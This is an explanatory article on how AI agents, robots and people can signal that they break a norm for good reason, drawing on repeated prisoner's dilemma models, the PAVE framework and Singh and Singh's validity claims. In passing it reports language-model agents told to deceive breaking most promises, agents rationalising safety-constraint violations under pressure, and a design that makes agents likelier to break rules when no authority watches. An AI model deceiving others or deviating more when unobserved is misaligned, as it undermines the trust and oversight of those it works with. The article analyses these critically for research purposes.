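# How AI agents can signal that they are breaking a norm for good reason

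## Why a justified violation is mistaken for defection

A norm is a standard of behaviour that the members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. People follow many norms, and so do machines that work around each other, such as driverless cars, warehouse robots, trading programs and software assistants editing the same code. Here, "agent" means any of these, including people. Norms let agents roughly predict what others will do, so they don't have to negotiate every encounter. But no norm fits every situation, and an agent sometimes has good reason to break one. The others usually see the breach but not the reason. If they take the breach for selfishness, they may punish the agent or stop cooperating with it, and that damage can outlast the emergency that caused it. Researchers in game theory, experimental economics and multi-agent systems have each studied parts of this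 problem. Aircraft, ships and cars use emergency signals to address it.

### Norms, exceptions and defections

Agents can break norms but not hard constraints. *Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the example of a school that forbids parking at its entrance. If the school puts up a barrier, the rule becomes a "regimented norm", which nobody can violate. The paper also distinguishes norms from conventions, such as walking on the right-hand side of the pavement. Someone who ignores that convention immediately bumps into people, whereas someone who breaks a norm by stopping in the middle of the street to greet a friend may feel no ill effect until passers-by object.

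The objection is a sanction, a response that rewards or penalises an agent for keeping or breaking a norm. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as normative when a widely shared, conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. On this account, a sanction also affects bystanders, because everyone who sees or hears of it learns what the group approves of. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) implements a similar idea in software. Each agent has a classifier that sorts observed behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a built-in motivation to punish what the group disapproves of.

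Such a classifier works on what an observer can see, which usually doesn't include motives. A deviation is any act that breaks a norm, whatever the motive. A justified exception is a deliberate deviation for a reason the other agents would accept if they knew it. A defection is a deviation that benefits the deviator and harms the others, with no such reason. Which of the two an agent has committed depends on whether the others would accept its reason, not on whether the agent is sincere.

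Suppose robots carry goods through a warehouse along narrow one-way aisles. Robot A is partway down an aisle when a sensor indicates that a battery in its load is leaking and heating up. The fireproof container is back at the entrance, and the permitted route to it runs the full length of the aisle and then past the packing stations, where people are working. So A turns round and drives the wrong way, and robot B, coming up the aisle in the right direction, has to brake and back out, losing time. B's cameras would record the same thing if A were merely late with a delivery. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a driver doing 100 km/h where the limit is 120, who may care about the environment or may simply be distracted.

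The actor, A, could close this gap by sending an observer, B, a deviation signal. This is a message, code or visible sign that an agent uses to tell others that it is breaking a norm, and possibly why. The part that gives the reason is called the rationale.

Deviations also happen by mistake. Game theorists model this as noise, a chance that an agent carries out its intended action wrongly, so that others see a deviation nobody chose. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) treats its title question as the one an observer has to answer in a noisy game. That question works for mistakes, but it leads the observer to misjudge justified exceptions. A drove the wrong way on purpose, so an observer that excused accidents and punished intentional breaches would punish A. The observer needs to know A's reason as well as its intent. Unlike an agent that makes a mistake, A knows about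 its deviation in advance and can announce it before anyone reacts.

### One deviation between two tit-for-tat players

The standard model for what happens next is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A and B meet in the aisles many times, without knowing which meeting will be the last. Each time, they choose simultaneously whether to keep to the norm (cooperate, C) or go the wrong way (defect, D). If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If only one defects, the defector saves time and gets 5, while the other is blocked and gets 0. If both defect, they jam the aisle and get 1 each. These numbers are customary, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) still uses them to test agents built on large language models.

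In a single meeting, a robot scores more by defecting whatever the other robot does (5 against 3 if the other cooperates, 1 against 0 if it defects), yet two defectors get 1 each where two cooperators would get 3. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) gives the defining conditions as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. The second condition means that steady cooperation earns the pair more per round (6 points) than taking turns exploiting each other (5 points).

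Repetition makes cooperation possible because each player can respond to the other's past behaviour. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Axelrod credited its success to four properties, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives an opponent that returns to cooperation, and it is easy for other players to understand.

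Now suppose both robots play tit-for-tat, and the leaking battery forces A to defect once, in round 3. Tit-for-tat doesn't take reasons into account, so it treats a forced defection, an accidental one and a selfish one the same way.

| Round | Moves of A and B, no signal | Points | Moves of A and B, signal believed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
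| 3 | **D**, C | 5, 0 | **D**, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 6 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |

Without a signal, B responds to A's defection by defecting in round 4, while A cooperates because B cooperated in round 3. In round 5, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. Because both robots are following their rule, they keep alternating like this indefinitely. Each gets 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of the earlier 3.

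A second accident can either lock the pair into mutual defection or end the feud. In round 6, A is due to cooperate and B to defect. If A defects by accident, both defect, each then copies the other's defection, and the pair stays at 1 point per round. If B cooperates by accident, both cooperate and the feud ends. When accidents keep happening, the pair moves among all four combinations of moves and, over a long game, spends a quarter of its time in each. Each player then averages (3 + 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2.25 points per round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this holds for any error rate above zero and below one half. When accidents are rarer, the pair stays longer in mutual cooperation but also longer in feuds and mutual defection, so the shares don't change. This is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) reports that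 tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

Tit-for-tat handles accidents better when players move simultaneously than when they take turns. Neill also studied the turn-taking version, which is arguably closer to two robots reacting to each other in an aisle. In that version, a single accidental defection is enough to start an unbroken run of punishment payoffs immediately, because each player's next move copies the other's last defection.

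The same thing can happen to language-model agents. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had pairs of agents play 30 rounds with a 10% chance that any move would flip. In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, one returning to cooperation as the other struck back, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection that lasted to the end. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a better outcome in a game about choosing quantities, where the experimenters injected one hostile move. The language-model agent retaliated in that round and went back to cooperating in the next, but only after the experimenters had made its opponent concede.

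One objection to this model comes from Leibo and colleagues, who point out that theories built on tit-for-tat concern partners who remember each other, whereas norms mainly govern strangers who may never meet again. In a large warehouse, B may never get a "round 4" with A, and the penalty would come from other robots or from a shared record. A justified violation would still be punished, because the response would depend on the act, with no access to the reason for it.

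### The same deviation with a signal

In the right-hand half of the table, A sends a signal in round 3 and B acts as if the claim were true. Both cooperate in round 4, A because it copies B's cooperation from round 3. The loss is limited to round 3, when the pair collects 5 points instead of 6.

Without a signal, A and B each finish ten rounds with 26 points. If A signals and B believes it, A finishes with 32 and B with 27. Both would have had 30 without an emergency. Believing the signal therefore gains B only one point over ten rounds, and B's running total does not stay ahead of its total without a signal until round 9. Retaliating gives B 5 points immediately, so an observer that expects few further meetings has a selfish reason to retaliate even when it fully accepts the explanation.

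A's 32 points may be misleading. The model awards 5 points for any successful deviation and leaves the averted fire out of the score, so A appears to profit from its own emergency. That profit is an artefact of the scoring if the robot is honest, but a robot that made up the battery problem would really gain the 2 extra points. It would earn them with what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that don't lower the sender's score or bind anyone.

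### Forgiving without being told anything

B could also stop the feud without any information from A, by sometimes cooperating after a defection. Generous tit-for-tat does this with a fixed probability q, and always cooperates after the other player has cooperated. A higher q helps two such players recover faster from an accidental defection, but it also lets a selfish opponent gain more by defecting. The best q is the largest one that still gives the opponent no reason to defect.

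Take an opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation. It gains T − R = 2 points in the round of the defection. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the opponent R − S = 3 points. Defecting does not pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q ≤ 1/3.

An opponent that defects in every round gets 5 points whenever the generous player forgives and 1 point otherwise. That has to stay at or below the 3 points it could have by cooperating:

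5q + 1(1 − q) ≤ 3, so q ≤ 1/2.

Both limits must hold, so the lower one decides, and generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in three. In general terms q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}, which is the formula Molander derived. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the same formula but gives 25% for these payoffs, which is a slip.)

Molander concluded that a player can be this generous without risking exploitation. He is right that no opponent can do better than by cooperating honestly, but a selfish agent can still take a lot from its partner. A constant defector averages 2.33 points per round against generous tit-for-tat, compared with 1 against the strict version, while its victim's average drops from 1 to 0.67. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating averages exactly 3, the same as an honest cooperator, but holds its partner to about 2.17. At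 q = 1/3 the agent scores the same whether it alternates or cooperates, and at any higher rate it would score more by alternating.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) covers generosity and two other remedies that work without communication. A contrite player that has wrongly defected does not hit back when the other player retaliates. A Pavlov player repeats its move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one, so two Pavlov players follow an accidental defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperate again. The following comparison applies the payoffs above to each rule.

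| Rule both players follow | Points the pair loses after one forced deviation | Average per round for a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 per round, without end | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 |
| Pavlov | 5 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat plus a signal that observers always believe | 1 | 1 if it stays silent, 5 if it signals every time |

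Contrition does surprisingly well here, and it may be enough for two robots when the penalty is as mild as one lost round. But it works by letting B punish A for doing the right thing. If the penalty is exclusion from the warehouse, a robot that expects to be excluded has a reason to leave the battery where it is. Generosity has the same problem to a lesser degree, because B still retaliates two times out of three even when A was preventing a fire.

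The forgiveness rate also depends on conditions that a warehouse may not meet. One third is the maximum for an isolated pair. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* studies players with many neighbours, whose experience in one game spills over into how they play another. As the number of neighbours and the amount of spillover increase, the highest forgiveness rate that can still resist a lone constant defector falls. Very high noise also undermines generosity, because as the error rate approaches one half, a player's moves carry hardly any information about its intentions and constant defection becomes the best reply.

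Knowing that accidents happen can be enough to make an observer more lenient. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, never cooperated again with a player that had defected once, but started to do so when they told it that the other player could make mistakes. Their game had a known length of ten rounds, so refusing to forgive was not irrational. Such a warning makes an observer more lenient towards every deviation, whoever commits it, whereas a signal attached to one deviation lets the observer be lenient about that one and strict about the rest.

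### What a signal has to do

A deviation signal therefore has to tell observers what is happening, be hard to exploit, and leave the norm standing.

A signal telling observers what is happening has to reach B before B retaliates, in a form that B cannot mistake for something else. Vinitsky and colleagues discuss the car horn, which drivers use both to scold and to warn of danger, so a driver may feel punished by a well-meant warning. Hazard lights have a narrower meaning and cause less confusion. In the aisle, B has to learn that A knows it is going the wrong way, and that it would be more useful for B to back out than to stand its ground.

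A signal needs to resist exploitation by pretenders, agents that defect and falsely claim a justified exception. As the last row of the table shows, a pretender collects 5 points per round for as long as the others believe it, while they collect nothing. It also has far more use for the signal than an honest agent, which needs it only in emergencies. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed agents to deceive, those agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. Once observers respond by ignoring all such messages, the honest robot with the leaking battery again faces the situation shown in the left half of the first table.

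Even a truthful signal can weaken the norm. In the model of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent that could have punished another's behavior but didn't registers approval of it, so a third robot watching B let A through would learn that wrong-way driving is acceptable. Leibo and colleagues hold that conventions persist through precedent, so each unexplained exception slightly weakens the convention. But if B punished A, the third robot would wrongly learn that a robot with a burning load should keep to the arrows. A waiver, which is a decision to record a violation but not punish it, avoids both problems. An entry such as "wrong way in a one-way aisle, leaking battery, no penalty" confirms that the aisle is one-way, so a newcomer who learns the local rules from the log will still drive with the arrows.

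## Deciding whether to break the norm and whether to say so

Robot A has a battery heating up in its load. It first has to decide whether to turn round, which means working out whether the norm actually conflicts with what it needs to do, whether a permitted action would work as well, how small a breach would be enough, and whether there is time to ask permission. It considers whether an announcement would help or harm only after that, because even a perfectly believable signal can't justify a deviation that A didn't need to make.

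### From the conflict to the request for permission

Some conflicts largely disappear once an agent considers what a norm is for. *Blind Refusal* (2026), which examines how language models treat requests to get around rules, distinguishes breaking a rule's letter from breaking its spirit. In one example, a park has a "no vehicles" rule and a parent wants to bring in a child's motorised wheelchair. In another, a doctor exceeds the standard dose because a patient's rare genetic condition makes that dose ineffective. The rulemakers weren't thinking of such cases and would hardly object, although an observer who goes by the wording will still see a violation. A's case is harder because A would break the spirit of the norm as well as its letter: one-way aisles exist to stop robots meeting head-on, and A is about to meet B head-on.

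The agent should also not have caused the conflict itself. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls it "norm avoidance" when an agent brings about the condition that excuses it from a norm and then breaks the norm. The paper excuses this only if the agent was pursuing another legitimate task that it could not have achieved otherwise. Aviation has a similar limit. According to *Legal Briefing*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a pilot surprised by bad weather is not punished for breaking rules to land safely, but a pilot who prepared badly may be.

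Instead of breaking a norm, a robot can nearly always stop. German law requires a driverless car that could continue only by violating traffic law to bring itself into a "minimal risk state" (Library of Congress, *Germany*, 2021). A warehouse robot can do something similar without much disruption to the rest of the fleet. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) describes a system that announces a "dead zone". Robots whose remaining routes don't cross it carry on, and the simplest strategy for the others is to drive up to it and stop. Parking and letting the fleet treat its position as a dead zone would be right for A if the problem were a spilled liquid, but here the battery would keep heating up among the shelves, away from the fireproof container at the entrance.

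If A has to deviate, it should deviate as little as possible. The US aviation regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) lets a pilot in an emergency deviate from any of the flight rules, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A should likewise drive back only as far as the entrance, slowly enough for B to react, and should not use the emergency to jump the queue at the charging station afterwards.

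Asking first is easier for robots than for most people. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (2023) describes fleets in which a central manager already clears each robot for each stretch of its route. In *Ensuring Progress for Multiple Mobile Robots via Space Partitioning, Motion Rules* (2021), a robot asks an arbiter for a spot for a set time, waits for the grant, and then must move there as quickly as it can. If A can get such a grant for the wrong direction, the manager has in effect changed the rule for this one trip and can send B elsewhere. A then has no deviation to explain, so asking is the best option whenever somebody with authority can answer in time.

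Aviation rules show what to do when nobody can give permission in time. Under the eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may deviate from an air traffic control clearance without first obtaining an amended one only in an emergency or in response to a collision-avoidance alert, and must then notify controllers as soon as possible. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that after an emergency deviation the pilot must also obtain an amended clearance. The exception therefore covers only the period in which the pilot could not ask.

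During that period, A can at least estimate what the answer would have been. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes judge rule-breaking by "virtual bargaining", which means imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. In their first experiment, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to alter his neighbour's property, for instance by painting the house blue, and participants judge whether Hank may do it without asking. The researchers report that neither fixed rules nor a simple sum of outcomes can explain the judgements. Virtual bargaining closely fits the definition of a justified exception, since both depend on what the others would accept.

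Negotiating, imagining a negotiation and simply following the rule cost different amounts of effort. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system choose the method m that maximises

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ],

where xₘ is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is what each affected party gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains, rather than adding them, means that one party's large gain can't make up for another's gaining nothing. This causes a difficulty in the aisle. B loses time, so unless the fire also threatens B, it has nothing to gain from this particular encounter and no reason to agree. B does have a reason to accept a general rule that lets any robot with a burning load turn round, because next time the load may be its own. *A Contractualist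 Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) supports putting the question that way. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, it counts a reason as valid when it concerns how anyone in a given position would fare.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues tried the approach on 240 cases involving AI agents, such as one that needs a protected file but can't reach the collaborator who owns it. In half of the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to reason from rules used few tokens but did badly on that half. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most tokens, and models that first chose a method came out in between. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the same idea of mutual benefit that they told the negotiating models to apply.

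### PAVE: a gate in front of the decision

An agent that reasons about exceptions may also rationalize them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) grades agents' reasoning from 0 to 5 on whether the agent holds to a constraint or constructs a justification for violating it. The best grade goes to an agent that names the constraint and refuses without bargaining. This standard is sensible for hard constraints, but it would give A a lower grade for reasoning correctly about the battery. For norms, the agent needs a test that distinguishes good reasons from convenient ones.

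Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built such a test for characters that a language model controls in a simulated town. The name stands for four modules: Perception, Assessment, Verdict and Emulation. Perception turns the scene into a structured record of what other agents are doing, how far away any authority figure is, and what hazards there are, each with a distance and a severity. Assessment then has the model produce five scores from 1 to 100:

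- risk: how likely the agent is to be caught and sanctioned
- empirical expectation: what share of nearby agents are keeping the rule
- normative expectation: how strongly others think one ought to keep it
- benefit: what the agent would gain by breaking it
- legitimacy: whether the situation justifies breaking it

The legitimacy score depends on three criteria: necessity (compliance would cause real harm), proportionality (the violation is the minimum action needed), and absence of alternatives (no compliant action would achieve the same outcome). In the Verdict module, an agent whose legitimacy score falls below its personal threshold must comply, whatever its other four scores are. Above the threshold, the agent weighs those four scores and may still comply. In Emulation, the agent carries out the decision, confines any violation to the rule in question, and tells nearby agents what happened.

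In one published run, a café fire breaks out near Carlos Cooper, a rule-abiding scientist who breaks a rule only when the legitimacy score for doing so passes his threshold of 65. While he is chatting, his score for breaking a traffic rule is 8. When the fire is two tiles away, the score rises to 91, and he goes the wrong way along a one-way street and crosses against a red light. When he is fifteen tiles from the fire, the score has dropped to 42, so he steps back onto the pavement and obeys the rules again.

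Yehia and colleagues tested for legitimate violation, deference to authority, bounded scope and a return to compliance. They used three scenarios: the café fire, the same fire with traffic officers on the escape route, and an ordinary street where scripted characters jaywalk in front of commuters who are 15 minutes late. They ran each scenario five times with each of four language models from 2024. In separate runs with GPT-4o, they removed the legitimacy gate or used ordinary generative agents, which have memory and planning but none of PAVE's modules. All figures below except the recovery times are rates per decision.

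| Agents | Break a traffic rule to escape the fire | Break an unrelated rule | Obey the officer | Jaywalk after seeing others do it | Recovery time (10-second ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAVE, GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 4.2 |
| PAVE, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| PAVE, Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| PAVE, GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 6.4 |
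| GPT-4o, PAVE without the gate | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.39 | – |
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.58 | – |

Nobody broke a rule before the fire, and by the following day the rate of rule-breaking at the same intersection had fallen to between 0.03 and 0.08 with GPT-4o. Thirty human evaluators rated PAVE's outputs 5.78 out of 7 on average, and those of the ordinary agents 3.42.

The comparison with ordinary agents makes PAVE look somewhat better than it should. Those agents mostly stayed put because they didn't register the fire as important. Their importance scale reserved high scores for rare social events such as a college acceptance, so a fire averaged 29 out of 100, and some agents queued at the red light during the kitchen fire. Removing the gate is a fairer test, and it shows that the gate clearly has an effect. Without it, the rate at which agents fled hardly changed,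 but violations of unrelated rules rose tenfold and jaywalking rose by roughly as much.

It is less clear how much the legitimacy score would help in an unfamiliar situation, because its prompt includes worked examples very close to the test scenarios. In these examples, a fire two tiles from a red light gets a score of 92, and time pressure at a red light gets 12. The prompt also includes the rules that time pressure doesn't amount to necessity and that other people's behaviour justifies nothing. The experiments therefore show that even small models can apply a test they have been given. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try contested emergencies or conflicting authorities.

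Another problem is that the empirical expectation rises from 50 to 75 in the published run with jaywalkers, when it should fall as neighbours break the rule. This is harmless with the gate, which makes Cooper wait anyway because his legitimacy score stays at 14 or below. But it undermines the paper's explanation that agents without the gate jaywalk because their empirical expectation is high, since under the prompt a high expectation is a reason to comply.

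The thresholds would need to change for a warehouse. The model infers them from each character's personality, and they range from 40 for a risk-taking fashion designer to 75 for a retired teacher. In a situation with a legitimacy score of 60, six of the ten characters may break the rule and four must keep it. That variety makes the town believable, but robot B can predict A's behaviour only if they share a threshold.

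PAVE also leaves out the deviation signal. After each act, the Emulation module writes every nearby agent a summary of under 20 words, stating what the actor did, how it turned out and whether the rule was followed. The prompt forbids including the actor's justification, which goes only into the actor's own memory. So Cooper's neighbours learn that he went the wrong way against a red light, but not why, unless they can see the fire themselves. Yehia and colleagues ask whether violations have lasting effects on trust between agents, but they measure whether agents go back to following the rules. They don't address Robot B's problem of telling A's emergency from A's impatience.

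### Singh and Singh: reasons that others can examine

*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) starts instead from the justification for deviating and distinguishes four kinds, illustrated with a driverless car. The car may deviate to serve its passengers' interests, such as by crossing the centre line to avoid a crash that might injure them. It may deviate to serve their values, such as by driving at night without headlights so that nosy neighbours can't see when they come and go. It may serve the public interest by blocking a side street, which it has no authority to do, so that an ambulance can pass. Finally, it may deviate to protest against the norm itself.

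A ground alone doesn't make a deviation defensible. Singh and Singh adapt three "validity claims" from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and in principle a defensible deviation satisfies all three. For the car that crosses the centre line, the objective claim is that a collision was imminent. The subjective claim is that the car believed so, even if it was mistaken. The practical claim is that crossing was justified in the circumstances, and it fails if the car risked several head-on collisions to avoid a minor bump.

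They support the scheme with court cases, arguing that lawyers have contested these far more thoroughly than survey participants would. In one, Sylvester Ploof was sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm came up, and he tied his sloop to a dock belonging to Henry Putnam. Putnam's employee untied it, the storm drove it ashore, and the family were injured and lost the boat. In *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam*, Judge Munson (1908) wrote for the Supreme Court of Vermont that necessity can justify entering someone else's property, and allowed Ploof's claim against Putnam to go ahead. Ploof was the actor, the employee was the observer, and the court treated the sanction, untying the sloop, as the possible wrong.

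Singh and Singh classify the case under objective validity because, they write, the facts of the storm were established. But in 1908 the court had heard no evidence. It assumed that Ploof's account was true and asked whether that would be enough. If the account was true, Ploof almost certainly thought his family was in danger, which is the subjective claim. The practical claim compares the use of a dock with four lives. Putnam objected that Ploof had not ruled out mooring to something else just as safely. Munson answered that Ploof had claimed a need to moor to this dock, and that the details were a matter for later proof. Robots could similarly make a short claim at the time and keep the evidence for it in a log.

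### Where the two schemes disagree

Both schemes normally give the same answer for A and its battery. Following the arrows would take a fire hazard past people, and parking would leave the battery burning among the shelves. Driving back to the entrance is the smallest action that would deal with the hazard. A's ground for breaking the norm is the public interest, together with the interest of the warehouse's owner. Small changes to the case lead the two schemes to different answers.

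| Situation | PAVE | Singh and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking battery, only B in the aisle | A may turn round | All three claims hold |
| Faulty sensor, no leak | A may turn round | Subjective claim holds, objective claim fails |
| Leaking battery, a person on foot in the aisle | A may turn round if no permitted route is safe | Practical claim may fail |
| Valuable order running late, aisle empty | A must comply | Owner's interest is a ground, and the claims may hold |
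| Leaking battery, fleet manager orders A to wait | A waits | The order is one more norm to weigh |

The pedestrian matters most, but none of PAVE's five scores measures how a deviation affects others. Risk covers only sanctions, and benefit covers only the actor. Proportionality measures whether the violation is the smallest that works, but even that violation may be far too dangerous. The practical claim does cover the effect on others. It is also the hardest part for a machine to evaluate in a few seconds, and Singh and Singh suggest asking a human in difficult cases.

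When the sensor is faulty, PAVE gives the right decision, since A can act only on what it perceives. But Singh and Singh's scheme gives an observer something to check afterwards, and it suggests that A should report a sensor reading rather than a fire. For late orders, PAVE's strictness seems preferable in a shared warehouse, because nearly every robot could cite its owner's interest nearly all the time.

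Neither scheme accounts for who caused the emergency. PAVE's legitimacy score depends only on the current situation, so an agent that had started the fire would pass. Munson recalls an old English case that offers a way to handle this. During a storm, a passenger threw another man's casket off a barge to save everyone aboard. The court held that he was entitled to, but that if the ferryman had overloaded the barge, the casket's owner could recover the loss from the ferryman. By the same reasoning, if A's operator had skipped the battery check, A should still turn round, but the operator should pay for B's delay.

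A could use PAVE's gate with a shared threshold and also check the harm to anyone in the way. Singh and Singh's three claims are better suited to the later review, when somebody has time to examine them.

### When to say nothing

If A decides to deviate, it will usually do better by announcing the deviation, for the reasons shown by the feud between the two tit-for-tat players. But sometimes an announcement does no good or does harm.

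If nobody is affected, a signal only distracts. A robot that drives the wrong way through an empty, locked aisle at night has nobody to warn, and robots that hear constant announcements may stop paying attention to them. A signal may also be unnecessary because an observer can already see the reason, as Putnam's employee presumably could during the storm. But an actor that stays silent may have overlooked someone. Levine, Franklin and colleagues imagine a New Year's Eve party that breaks a town's 10 p.m. noise rule, where all the affected neighbours are invited and have agreed. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the rule. So even if everyone affected consents, a signal may still be needed for whoever enforces the norm.

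A signal may also expose private facts, such as what is in a patient's delivery. Two American cases that Singh and Singh discuss suggest when privacy excuses an agent from signaling. In one, the US Supreme Court protected a therapist who withheld notes of a client's sessions from a court. In the other, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a classmate, Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. The psychiatrist had warned campus police but neither Tarasoff nor her parents, and California's Supreme Court held that the parents could sue. When someone is in danger, that person has to be told, even if this breaches confidentiality. So A may withhold its customer's name, but it has to tell B that it is coming.

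Finally, an announcement can invite exploitation. Suppose the trading programs in a market expect each other to keep posting prices, and one withdraws because its risk controls have failed. If it says so immediately, the others learn that it is vulnerable and can trade against it. It therefore has a strong reason to stay silent, but only until the fault is repaired.

The main objection to silence is that an undisclosed exception looks like defection once somebody discovers it. The observer learns that the actor hid a breach, and hears the reason only when the actor has an obvious motive to invent one. The ten-round game, in which A lost 6 points to B's retaliation, gives a rough estimate of the loss. If B finds out with probability d and retaliates immediately, A loses an average of 6d points by staying silent. When d is one half, A should stay silent only if it would lose more than 3 points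 by announcing the exception. This probably understates the loss from silence, because an observer that uncovers one hidden exception has reason to wonder about others. The silent agent also gives up a possible gain. Singh and Singh argue that a justified deviation is better evidence of an agent's benevolence and integrity than blind compliance is, but observers can give credit only for a justification they have heard.

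PAVE's risk score would make this worse because it falls towards zero when no authority is in sight. Other things being equal, an agent above its threshold is therefore more willing to break a rule when nobody is watching.

An agent that breaks a norm silently can check its decision by asking whether the others would still accept the deviation if they learned of it later. The trading program passes, since it can explain itself once the fault is fixed. A harder case is Singh and Singh's volunteer, who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application to compensate for the bank's bias against minorities. Singh and Singh consider this valid in all three respects. But it works only as long as the bank doesn't know, and the bank would hardly accept it as a justified exception if it found out, however good the cause.

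An agent can pass this check more convincingly if it records its reason at the time, even if it tells its neighbours nothing. German law requires the keeper of a driverless car to store the car's position, the commands it received from outside, and each authorisation of an alternative manoeuvre. US pilots who use their emergency authority must send a written report if the regulator asks for one. If A logs the temperature reading and its decision before it turns round, B's operator can later verify that the reason came before the deviation.

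## Choosing what the signal says

Once A has decided to turn round and warn B, it has to choose what to put in the warning. B needs enough detail to tell an emergency from impatience. But if A includes too much, B may still be processing the message when the two robots meet, and A may have revealed things about its customer that B doesn't need to know.

### The parts of a message

A deviation signal has up to six parts. The table gives A's message in full, with invented figures for the battery and the journey.

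| Part | What A sends | What B can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm broken | Driving against the arrows in aisle 7 | Expect A head-on, and rule out a navigation fault |
| Reason | Battery in my load leaking, 71 °C and rising | Judge whether the deviation is justified, and check with a heat camera |
| Scope | Direction rule only, all other rules still apply | Keep relying on A to respect speed limits and give way to people |
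| Expected duration | About 40 seconds | Choose between waiting and taking another route |
| Next action | Going to the fireproof container at the entrance | Predict A's path, and see afterwards whether A went there |
| Request | Back out and keep the entrance clear | Act at once, without working out what would help |

Stating the reason does the most to distinguish A from a selfish robot. Stating the scope, duration and next action also helps, though less obviously, because B can check whether A does what it said. If A says it is going to the container and then turns off towards the charging station, B has reason to doubt the whole message. Emergency Autoland, a system that lands a light aircraft when its pilot can't, broadcasts a similar mix of facts by radio.

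Such commitments can backfire. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robots that fail repeatedly, describes an earlier experiment in which a robot promised to do better and then failed again. It lost more trust than a robot that had not responded to its failure. The promise was about performance rather than timing, but an optimistic "40 seconds" could plausibly reduce trust in the same way, so A should announce a time it expects to beat.

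The shortest useful message is "Wrong way in aisle 7, fire risk, back out," which keeps the norm, the reason and the request. The fleet can settle the other parts in advance by agreeing that a robot suspends only the norm it names, that a robot reporting a fire risk always heads for the nearest fireproof container, and that the exception ends when it arrives. The message shouldn't be any shorter, because without the request B would have to work out whether to reverse or stand still, and without the reason A would simply be ordering B out of the way, as a robot in a hurry would. A shared codebook could reduce the message to a code and an aisle number, but a visiting robot from another manufacturer might not have the codebook.

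Deciding how much of the reason to give is harder. Three simulations by overlapping groups of researchers each supported a different option: giving the whole context, giving the rule behind the decision, and giving only the facts that matter to the values of those involved.

### Poros shares the whole context

*Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework called Poros and tests it on simulated phone calls. Each simulated person has a software agent that decides whether an incoming call rings or stays silent. Callers want an answer and people nearby in a meeting or library want quiet, so norms can conflict, for example when a relative calls urgently during a meeting.

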